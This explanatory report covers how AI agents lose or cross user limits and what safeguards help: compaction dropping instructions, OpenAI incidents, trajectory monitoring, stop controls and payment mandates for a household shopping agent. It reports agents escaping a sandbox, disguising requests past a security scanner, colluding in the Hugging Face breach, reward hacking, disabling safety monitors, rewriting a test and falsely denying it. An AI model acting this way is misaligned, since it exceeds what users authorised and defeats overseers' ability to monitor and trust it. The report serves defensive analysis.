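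The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived and 28 of the 75 where it was lost. Losing the instruction therefore made deletion much more likely, though the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions where this happened. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions. In one of these, it asked for confirmation and issued a delete command at the same time.

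In a broader test, the researchers inserted limits into long conversations and research tasks. On average, the summaries kept 17 per cent of the limits. They built many of the conversations by joining shorter ones on similar topics, so these may not be typical of a single long job. But even among 126 limits that people had written in real software projects, no summariser kept more than 28.6 per cent.

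Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether seven models would break a rule when a later request conflicted with it. In one task, the rule prohibited email to anyone outside the company, and the user later asked the agent to email an outside lawyer. The models broke the rule in none of 189 trials when it was still in their context. They broke it in 30 per cent of trials after compaction, and in none when Chen put the rule back after compaction. Repeating the rule may have worked better in this test than in the inbox experiment because each trial ended with a single action, while the inbox agent had many more chances to disobey.

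Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models tend to follow the general rules without being told. A household agent may likewise refuse to publish the couple's card number even if its summary omits that rule, but it has no reason to avoid the corner shop unless the summary includes that instruction.

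The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the organisation-specific rules in 7 per cent of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company could therefore make an agent less reliable just by changing its summariser.

Stronger models also lose limits when they summarise. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating and told them to preserve constraints in their summaries. On average, the first summary was missing about one rule and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Some agents began cheating before they had summarised anything, so the study doesn't show that losing the rules caused the cheating.

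Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the first summary after each instruction kept 81 per cent of the users' 269 constraints. It lost 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 37 per cent of the instructions about what not to do or touch. If every summary independently lost 37 per cent of such instructions, about 10 per cent would remain after five summaries. The real figure could be higher, since an instruction stated clearly in one summary may be more likely to survive the next.

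### Why the small inbox was weak evidence

Yue said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked on her "toy inbox" for weeks. That showed the agent would usually wait while her instruction was in its context. But if the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, she hadn't tested what the agent would do afterward.

The inbox experiment shows that more testing on a small inbox would have helped little. Its 460 emails came to about 157,000 tokens, or roughly 340 each, so the agent would have reached the 100,000-token trigger for compaction after about 290 emails. A test inbox of 50 emails would have used about 17,000 tokens and never triggered compaction, so even a thousand runs would not have shown how the agent behaves afterward.

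Some failures show up if a user repeats a small test often enough. A former OpenAI engineer gave Goldman the example of an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, which has only a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 independent steps right. A small test can miss failures caused by compaction, which changes what the agent knows partway through the job. Summaries are also more likely to drop limits as conversations get longer. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, summaries kept about 90 per cent of limits at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000.

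A better test would use a copy of the real inbox, or a login that can read mail but not delete it. OpenClaw users can trigger compaction with a command, so Yue could have triggered it, asked the agent what limits it was under, and watched whether it still waited. The couple could run the same test on a year of past orders before giving their agent a payment card.

### Three places to keep a limit

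A user can state a limit in the conversation, save it in a file that the program reloads on every run, or have separate software check each action before it happens.

| What goes wrong | Conversation | Reloaded file | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction removes the limit | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented for actions it covers |
| The agent sees the limit and ignores it | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented for actions it covers |
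| The limit is out of date | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| The user approves a bad action | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

A limit stated in the conversation is the easiest kind to set, and it suits a short job. Labelling the limit as important helps a little. When Wang and colleagues did this, one summariser kept the limit 38 per cent of the time instead of 24. Repeating the limit also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions, far more than most people would tolerate.

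OpenClaw's saved files, such as MEMORY.md, survive compaction, and after the incident Yue's agent wrote her rule into one. But the program still has to put the file's contents back in front of the model. In Chen's tests, a rule that arrived as a memory entry and then went through compaction was almost as vulnerable as one in a user's message. When the rule was in the system message, which the program did not summarize, compaction caused no extra violations.

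A model can maintain such a file for the user. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting limit into a separate list, and attach the list to every summary. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the limits. Letting the couple see and correct the list would be sensible, so that they could add limits the model missed and delete any that no longer apply.

Saved records can also go wrong when a program condenses them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, condensed memories kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use. For example, "They approved a $40 cheese for the party" could become "They approve of $40 cheese". Labelling each memory with what it authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

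An instruction in a message or a file cannot force the agent to obey, and some agents remember a limit and cross it anyway. As one of OpenClaw's maintainers says in VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, "Prompts aren't enforcement." A separate check can block an action even if the model has forgotten the limit or decided to ignore it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes settings that block all commands on the user's computer, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. The user can also have OpenClaw ask for approval before every command, or only before those not on the list. If OpenClaw needs approval and cannot reach anyone, it blocks the command by default.

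Such a check needs to distinguish reading from deleting. If Yue had approved her email program as a whole, the agent could have used it for both. If she had required approval for every command, she would have received so many requests for harmless searches that she might have stopped reading them. A read-only login would have been simpler, since the agent only needed to suggest deletions. She could then have approved a single list and had an ordinary program delete exactly those emails.

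### Making a stop work

Yue's later messages should have stopped the agent even though it had lost her first instruction. They probably failed because of how OpenClaw recognised stop commands. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her a plain "stop" was built into the software. But OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" only in a version numbered for 24 February, just after the incident. Her messages most likely reached the model as ordinary conversation, so whether the agent stopped depended on the model's response.

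All three phrases now work, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, but only when the phrase is the whole message. OpenClaw would still treat "Stop, that's my real inbox" as ordinary conversation. By default, it passes such a message to the model at the model's next turn, so if the agent has started a command that loops through the inbox, the message may wait until the loop finishes. In another mode, messages wait until the entire job is over. Users can also choose a mode in which any new message aborts the current work.

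The delay matters because software acts quickly. If an agent trashes five emails a second, it trashes 900 in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last. A limit of 20 a minute would reduce that to 60, and would hardly inconvenience someone whose inbox took years to fill.

A stop command must also end work that the agent has started elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* describes sub-agents, helpers that work in the background and report back when they finish. OpenClaw's /stop command ends the current run, clears queued messages and stops the sub-agents that the run started. Stopping background commands takes a separate instruction, which OpenClaw advises users to give through the agent. That is a poor arrangement when the user is stopping the agent because it isn't following instructions.

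Killing the program may not end the task. Since September 2026, some interrupted OpenClaw tasks have resumed after a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026). This is useful after a power cut, but someone who restarts the computer after an emergency stop could also restart the task. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, had a similar feature when its scheduled tasks launched in February. Willison noted that if the computer was asleep when a task was due, Cowork ran it once the computer woke up. Closing the laptop would therefore only have postponed the task.

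Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Yue could look in the trash for the emails, but if the agent had sent replies to them, nobody could have taken those back. The couple might have an hour to cancel a grocery order before the shop packs it. They would need a list of completed and half-finished actions, with any deadlines for undoing them. The list should come from the shop's records because the agent's summary might leave something out.

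Either partner should be able to stop the household's agent from their own phone, without the other's agreement, since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a runaway order. The control should tell the agent to stop and also block new purchases at the payment account, so that buying stops even if the agent doesn't respond. Scheduled orders should stay off until one partner turns them back on, and the couple will need to buy their own milk until then.

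## OpenAI's long-running models and the limits they crossed

By the time Yue's email agent started deleting, it had probably lost its instruction to wait, but an agent can also cross a limit that it still remembers. In 2026 some OpenAI staff used an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It also found ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models, and OpenAI suspended its use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the incidents and the safeguards that followed.

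### More attempts, more limits

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, while the new one kept trying. This persistence helps with a hard problem, because the hundredth approach may work after 99 have failed, but it also gives the model more chances to find a gap in its restrictions.

Making more attempts raises both a model's chance of solving a problem and its chance of breaking a restriction. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of solving the problem and a 1 in 200 chance of finding a way round a restriction, which the model then uses. A model that gives up after five attempts solves the problem about 5 per cent of the time and breaks a restriction about 2 per cent of the time. A model that makes up to 200 attempts, stopping when it succeeds, solves the problem 87 per cent of the time and breaks a restriction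 about 32 per cent of the time. If the problem has no solution, the second model uses all 200 attempts, and its chance of breaking a restriction rises to 63 per cent.

### Slack or GitHub

In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significantly better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much the small model changes at each step. The model had been told to post results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It was running in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have prevented this. After an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox, got out, and published its result.

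The model should have followed the word "only" in the instruction about Slack, because that instruction limited what this agent could do, while the contest's rules described how entrants normally submit. A sensible rule is that a user's limit outranks anything the agent reads while working. The model could have posted to Slack and mentioned that the contest also called for a GitHub submission. Likewise, if the couple say "share the meal plan only with us" and the agent reads on a recipe site that members should post their menus, it should at most ask the couple whether to post theirs.

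OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak helped other researchers, but closing the submission would have been just as ineffective if it had contained private data.

The new model may have been better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessors, as well as more persistent. OpenAI says that earlier models gave up on the GitHub step, but also that they "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", which suggests that some of them may have looked. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a model searching for a way out of its sandbox is a serious problem even if it doesn't find one.

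### When each step looks acceptable

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt. The model then disguised what it was sending so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told the user that this was the purpose.

Most safeguards for assistants check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. OpenAI concluded that such checks can't track what a long series of actions is meant to achieve. The household could have the same problem. Suppose the couple have banned the corner shop, and their payment software blocks an order there. The agent then opens an account with a courier app, saves the corner shop's street as a collection point, and orders two litres of milk from the nearest shop. The couple allow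 couriers, saving an address is harmless, and milk is on the list. Someone would have to see the blocked order and the next three steps together to realise that the agent is getting round the ban.

Trajectory monitoring means checking where a whole sequence of actions is heading, as well as whether each action is allowed. The monitor has to keep a record of refusals, because a blocked attempt affects how the agent's next actions should be interpreted. A capable agent also learns from repeated refusals what a check overlooks. Claude Code's auto mode handles this crudely, by returning decisions to the user after three blocks in a row.

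### The pause and what followed

OpenAI made several changes before it restored limited access. It turned the incidents into new tests, because its existing tests had missed these behaviours. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It added a monitor that reviews the agent's whole trajectory and can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. Users also got better tools for inspecting long sessions, which show details such as what the agent did and when the monitor stepped in.

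To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its user's account without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, but issuing it still looks serious rather than minor.

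OpenAI also reports that the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, that the memory training kept the model aligned through longer runs, and that it saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. It gives no figures for these claims, and doesn't say how many situations it replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught, or how often they raised false alarms. The model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so some replays may have gone well by luck. Because OpenAI changed several things together, its results don't show how much the monitor contributed.

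The missing false-alarm rate matters because if 19 of every 20 pauses are false alarms, users may soon press "continue" without looking, as they do with permission prompts. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but thinks its safeguards catch attempts to break the rules without addressing why the model makes them. He expects smarter models to find gaps in the safeguards that nobody has anticipated.

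OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did in agentic coding tests, though still rarely. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its successor, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. If the flags depended on that reasoning, Astra's lower count could partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

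OpenAI now offers a form of monitoring to outside developers. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Developers also have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so a false alarm is more disruptive than in OpenAI's internal version. A household would still need to require approval or set a hard limit for any action it couldn't cancel.

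### Codex's Goal and Persistent modes

Meanwhile, OpenAI was giving its customers more persistent agents. Its coding agent, Codex, has a Goal Mode that became generally available on 21 May 2026, according to Owen's *Codex Goal Mode & Remote Computer Use*. The user sets an objective and a test of success, and Codex keeps working towards the objective across interruptions. Users can also correct Codex while it works. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* suggests adding instructions, such as asking to see a preview before Codex posts anything.

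In August, WIRED found an unreleased Persistent mode in Codex's public code. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* describes an agent that works until the user puts it to sleep, with a related "Proactivity" feature that lets it create follow-up tasks for itself. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* examines the instructions that OpenAI wrote for the mode. They tell the agent to sleep between pieces of work and choose when to wake up, typically after one to three minutes if something is happening and later if progress is slow. Before it sleeps, it must save four things:

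- its goal
- the recent status of the work
- the completion criteria
- the time of its next check-in

Under the instructions, the agent should send few messages. It shouldn't contact the user just because it has woken up, and it shouldn't repeat old news. The instructions also contain the sentence "Persistence does not broaden that scope", where "that scope" means what the user has authorised. In the article's example, Codex has permission to repair one faulty test and notices the same risk in two other places. It has to ask before changing them.

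The article sorts background agents by who decides when they work and who decides what they do:

| Type of agent | Who decides when it works | Who decides what it does | Household equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | User | User | "Order milk every Monday" |
| Goal Mode | Agent | User, by setting the finish line | "Find a cheaper supermarket, then stop" |
| Persistent mode | Agent | Agent, within its permissions | "Look after our food" |

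Completion criteria suit a software repair, which is over once the tests pass, but keeping a house stocked with milk has no end point. The instructions don't allow the agent to end ongoing monitoring that the user requested on its own, so the couple would have to set an expiry date themselves. They would also want less frequent check-ins, because waking every two minutes means 720 checks a day and the reorder rule needs only one, each evening. If the agent sent a needless message after 1 per cent of the 720 checks, the couple would get about seven a day. Under the instructions, though, the agent should rely on existing notifications where it can, such as the shop's delivery alert.

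*Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the mode leaves Codex's sandbox and approval settings unchanged and that changes outside the user's own system still need approval. The limit therefore depends partly on these settings, not only on the agent following its instructions. But the July report describes a persistent model that escaped from a sandbox. Even with the same permissions, an agent that runs all night has far more opportunities to test them.

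An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in August that the company was testing the mode, but said it had "no immediate plans to launch it". The mode was still disabled on OpenAI's servers in early September, and no release had been reported by early December. OpenAI's Dots, which also work between conversations, are a separate product.

### Tasks with no safe way to give up

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal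 research model that the investigators call highly persistent.

The test required the agents to exploit a program through one specified weakness, which was impossible in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. The instructions stated this restriction clearly, and the agents discussed it at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. They also recognised that attacking another company was outside their task. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so some details may be wrong, but the tested agents repeatedly mentioned the restriction in their own messages.

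OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four causes in the models' behaviour: unauthorised communication, agents adopting one another's goals, reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend), and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their main message board.

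Persistence and reward hacking are hard to separate here, because the agents that persisted were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to get the required answers by cheating. Some kept going for days anyway because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the answers.

OpenAI's remedy is to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Suppose a passing result earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A forbidden workaround with a 10 per cent chance of passing then earns 0.1 points on average, more than reporting failure. If an honest report of failure instead earns 0.5 and a failed workaround loses 1, the workaround averages −0.8 and the agent should report. However, an agent with a 40 per cent chance of succeeding legitimately, and no penalty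 for failing, would also score higher by giving up, because trying averages only 0.4. The reward for stopping therefore has to depend on whether the task was impossible, which the grader may not know.

These agents were also working without many of the protections in OpenAI's products. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also hadn't been running its monitors of agents' reasoning on the July evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

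### Routine instructions read as permission

On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off safety alerts because a researcher had told it not to send messages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account. The researcher wanted test tasks based on employee feedback in Slack, and told the agent not to post there while searching. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) explains that the instruction was meant to prevent leaks. When the monitoring system stalled, the agent at first decided that automatic safety alerts were exempt, and a sub-agent agreed. The agent then reversed this decision and ordered the sub-agent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording problems, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

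Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was assigned to copy part of a program from an existing example. Another agent had warned it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the work to a sub-agent, it weakened the warning to monitoring "as appropriate" to the example, and both agents took the new wording as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether Astra had removed the monitor, Astra said it hadn't.

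OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News, but its systems did not automatically stop either agent. It has since told the automatic reviewer of its internal coding work to block attempts to disable monitoring. The change in Astra's instructions resembles context compaction, except that here a limit was weakened when one agent passed it to another. "Never buy nuts" could become "avoid nuts where appropriate" in the same way, so an agent that delegates should pass on the user's limits word for word.

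In other incidents, agents also assumed they had permission that nobody had given them. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused because it doubted that the next step was allowed, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes a June test in which a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something its task required. The model reasoned that this was allowed because the wallet's details were public. OpenAI didn't identify that incident until September.

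### How much does over-persistence explain?

According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggests that the October cases could be examples of what it calls "benign" over-persistence. On this account, the agents were so focused on finishing that they treated a safeguard as one more obstacle, and were not specifically trying to avoid supervision. That fits the GitHub case well, since the model had already done the difficult part and could have stopped, but spent another hour on the submission.

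Forgetting is a weaker explanation, although it may have contributed, since OpenAI's memory training helped on long runs. The model that disguised its request had just encountered the scanner and described what it was doing, and both October agents considered whether to keep the monitoring. Mowshowitz also doubts that the July model forgot its restrictions and thinks its goals overrode them.

Training may have taught the agents to cheat. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted by Financiarul, suggests that when a grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes the agent more likely to use the same method again. In a run that contributed to the main Hugging Face model, OpenAI saw that complex cheating increased and that training reinforced it. This explanation is compatible with over-persistence, since rewarding only finished tasks could teach agents both to cheat and to persist too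 long. But if it is right, telling agents to give up sooner wouldn't be enough, because an agent can also cheat on its first attempt.

A more worrying possibility is that the models tend to evade monitoring and look for excuses to do so. Theoretical work on shutdown offers a reason a goal-directed agent might do this. Over-persistence also doesn't easily explain Astra's false denial, since the copying was finished by then. But the Sol agent left the monitor recording, which would be an odd choice for an agent trying to hide. The published cases can't settle the question, partly because OpenAI investigates when an agent disables a safety monitor, while an agent that removes some unimportant component to finish a job probably won't appear in an incident report.

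OpenAI plans paired evaluations to separate the two explanations. For example, testers could give an agent the same job twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an equally inconvenient but harmless component. If the agent removed both equally often, over-persistence or careless reading would be the more likely cause. If it removed the monitor more often, that would suggest evasion. So far, OpenAI says it doesn't "have a satisfying explanation for this behavior".

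The couple can protect themselves without knowing the answer. If one of them says "don't message me at work", an over-persistent agent and an evasive one might both use that request as a reason to turn off the bank's fraud alerts. The agent shouldn't have access to that setting.

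## Spending authority that outlasts a single purchase

An agent that forgets a spending limit, or reasons its way around one, does less harm if the payment system enforces the limit separately. Assistants such as Dots and Duet mostly avoid the issue by having the user approve each purchase. But if a household runs low on milk while both partners are at work, they may approve the purchase too late. The alternative is to give the agent standing permission to buy within stated limits.

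Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* found that only 9 per cent of consumers were open to an AI that buys things independently within limits they have set. In late 2026, Mastercard's chief executive still described the market as being in its "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026).

### One grocery order, step by step

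Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It gives shops and payment companies a common way to verify what an agent may buy. Google has since added support for payments while the user is absent and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls a signed permission a mandate. When the user is present, they see the finished basket and its price, and sign a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. When they expect to be absent, they sign an "open" mandate that sets conditions, and the agent can later sign for a basket that meets those conditions.

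Suppose that on Monday the couple want six litres of milk and a dozen eggs by Friday, from either of two supermarkets, for no more than $25. The order would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable shops, products and quantities. The Payment Mandate sets the maximum price, the card, the dates and the shops that may receive the money.
2. A screen that doesn't depend on a language model shows both mandates to one of the couple, who approves them with a fingerprint. The software signs the mandates and ties them to this agent's digital key, so no other agent can use them.
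3. On Wednesday the agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed statement of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs closed versions of both mandates for that basket.
5. The company that supplies the card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the amount, shop and date. If they fit the couple's conditions, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the products and quantities, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
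7. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Conventional software has to make these checks, even if a shop uses a language model to talk to the agent. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent malicious text from manipulating an agent, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. A shop that can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions can ask the couple to approve it themselves.

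Afterwards, the mandates and receipts show what the couple signed, what the agent bought and whether the payment went through. They don't show whether the agent understood the couple. If one of them asked for oat milk, the agent wrote "milk", and the other approved the screen without reading it, the record shows valid consent to dairy milk. AP2 also doesn't specify how to settle disputes or how long to keep the evidence.

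### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a related standard, Verifiable Intent, and released it in March 2026. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) gives reordering groceries as an example of what a consumer might delegate.

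Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a draft with three layers of signed records. The card provider issues the first, which identifies the user and lasts about a year. The user signs the second, which holds the limits and lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. When the agent buys something, it signs the third, in two parts that last about five minutes. One part goes to the payment network with the final amount, and the other goes to the shop with the final basket. A shared code lets the network and the shop confirm that they are handling the same order. If the user is present and approves the basket directly, the third layer is unnecessary and the agent only passes on the approval.

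Under the 30-day maximum, the couple would have to sign at least 13 times a year to keep the agent shopping continuously. They should review its permissions about that often anyway.

Software can enforce an amount or an approved merchant, but Verifiable Intent treats a product's name, brand and size as background information. Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, similarly says that the shop should reject an order that exceeds the authorised total, but only flag it for review if the products differ from those the user authorised. If an agent replaced the couple's chicken with whey powder at the same price, the shop might therefore review the order but not refuse it.

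The guide also has the shop compare its price with the total the user authorised, so the shop can see that total. A seller who knows the couple will pay up to $25 has a reason to charge $25. AP2's design puts the price limit in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the wallet, card network and payment processor, so a shop that uses an outside processor need not see it.

### Why a standing objective doesn't fit on the form

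AP2's item list works well for milk and eggs. Each entry lists the acceptable products and the exact quantity the basket must contain. The agent could pick between two brands of eggs but couldn't add a second dozen to take advantage of a discount.

Nobody could write "near 100 g of protein per person per day" as such a list without choosing the diet in advance. Developers can define new kinds of condition, including a protein band, but a shop that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as unmet. The item list also can't be split across several baskets, so for a standing grocery order the couple would have to sign a new list each time or leave products out of the permission and limit only the shops and the money. Mastercard's own report puts "Keep household spend within targets" at a later stage of delegation than buying within a mandate.

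AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows repeat payments, with a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. But another rule in the protocol bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. Read literally, that rule would prevent a second successful payment under the same mandate. Whoever builds the couple's wallet will need to know which rule takes precedence.

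### Five orders of $100

Suppose the couple also let the agent buy household supplies, with limits of $120 an order and $300 a month. In December it places five orders of $100. Each is under $120, so a program that checks only the per-order limit approves all five, and the couple spend $500.

The program has to remember earlier orders. If a is the price of the new order and T is the total of this month's earlier orders, it should approve the new one only if:

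- a ≤ 120
- T + a ≤ 300

The first three orders bring T to $300, and the program refuses the fourth.

That still isn't enough if the agent works on two tasks at once. After two orders, $100 remains. One task is buying detergent and the other is buying nappies for a visiting niece. The agent checks the balance for both tasks before placing either order, finds $100 each time, and places two $100 orders. The total is now $400, although each order followed the rule.

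Dakota, a payments company, warns its developers that reading the remaining budget reserves nothing, so another payment can use the money before the first one goes through. A shared record of commitments prevents this by reserving the money before either task places an order. If the detergent task reserves $100 first, nothing is left for the nappy task, which has to wait or ask. When the final bill comes to $94, the record releases the other $6. This is the same idea as the inventory position in stock control, which counts milk on order as well as milk in the fridge.

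A shared spending limit has to cover everything that can spend the money. If each partner has an assistant from a different company, and each assistant has its own $300 limit, the household's real limit is $600. The card issuer or wallet is the best place to keep the running total, because both assistants' orders pass through it.

How a monthly limit is counted also affects how much an agent can spend. Dakota counts spending separately for each payee, so a $300 limit with three approved shops would allow $900 a month. Its months begin on the 1st, so an agent could spend $300 at one shop on 31 December and another $300 there the next day. A limit on spending in any 30 consecutive days would prevent the second payment.

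Changing a spending limit can accidentally reset the count of what has already been spent. Dakota previously required customers to cancel a permission and create a new one to change its limit, which gave the agent the full new amount to spend. If the couple had spent $250 of their $300 and raised the limit to $400 in this way, the agent could have spent another $400 instead of $150. Dakota now lets customers amend a permission while keeping its spending history.

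An AP2 budget covers the whole mandate and doesn't reset each month. A year-long mandate with a $3,600 budget, allowing one order of up to $120 a week, would let the agent spend $480 in the first four weeks. To enforce a limit of $300 a month, the couple would need a separate mandate for each month. Developers also need to check the units, because AP2 states the limit for a single order in cents, while its example budget appears to be in dollars. A $300 budget entered as 30,000 cents could be read as $30,000.

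The household's permission needs six limits:

| Limit | What could happen without it | How AP2 handles it |
|---|---|---|
| $120 per order | The agent spends the whole month's money on one basket | Maximum amount |
| $300 per month | Five acceptable orders add up to $500 | Total budget in a mandate that lasts one month |
| Two named shops | The agent pays an unknown seller | List of merchants |
| Household supplies only | The agent buys a $100 gift card from an approved shop | No category limit; the user can list products |
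| Ends on 31 December | The agent keeps buying after the couple have forgotten the permission | Expiry date |
| Either partner can cancel | The agent keeps buying after a disagreement or a fault | Left mostly to the agent's software |

The last entry is the weakest. AP2 recommends that the agent's software let users manage their active mandates, but managing them through a separate wallet is outside AP2's scope. The couple also need a cancel button at the wallet or card issuer, and it should stop any payment that hasn't yet gone through.

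### Older ways to authorise payments in advance

People gave standing permission to spend their money long before AI agents existed, and the law already covers much of it. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, defines a preauthorised transfer as one the customer has authorised in advance to recur at substantially regular intervals, such as a monthly gym fee. The customer must sign or similarly authenticate the authorisation and receive a copy. They can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. If the amount differs from the previous payment, the payee or the bank must send notice at least 10 days ahead, though the customer can choose to hear only about amounts outside an agreed range.

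Much of this would suit a shopping agent. The couple should get a copy of what they signed, be able to cancel through the bank, and be told about unusual amounts. But the notice periods only work when the payee and date are known in advance. An agent that notices on Thursday that the detergent is low can't give 10 days' notice of Friday's order. Purchases at irregular intervals from whichever shop is cheapest may not count as preauthorised transfers. Regulation E also doesn't cover purchases on credit.

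Britain's variable recurring payments are closer to what the couple need. A customer authorises a regulated company to take payments from their bank account, up to a maximum for each payment and for each period. The bank checks those limits itself, and the customer can withdraw consent through either the company or the bank. The largest UK banks have had to offer these payments for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts. Sweeping is less risky than ordering groceries, because money moved by mistake still belongs to the customer instead of a shop.

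The UK's Direct Debit Guarantee goes further and entitles customers to an immediate refund from their bank if a payment contains an error, such as the wrong amount or date. The guarantee works because the bank can compare the payment with an agreed bill and recover the money from a known organisation. If the agent buys lentils that nobody wants, the shop has still charged the right amount on the right day, so there is no payment error to refund.

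### Why banks restricted agents

In October 2026, several large US banks restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Some customers had given agents their banking usernames and passwords. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays an Axios report that some agents seemed to try things their users hadn't asked for, and that some had contacted bank call centres. Reuters confirmed the restrictions through two people familiar with them. Neither news organisation reported a confirmed loss to a customer, and Morgan Stanley, which also blocks outside agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its systems.

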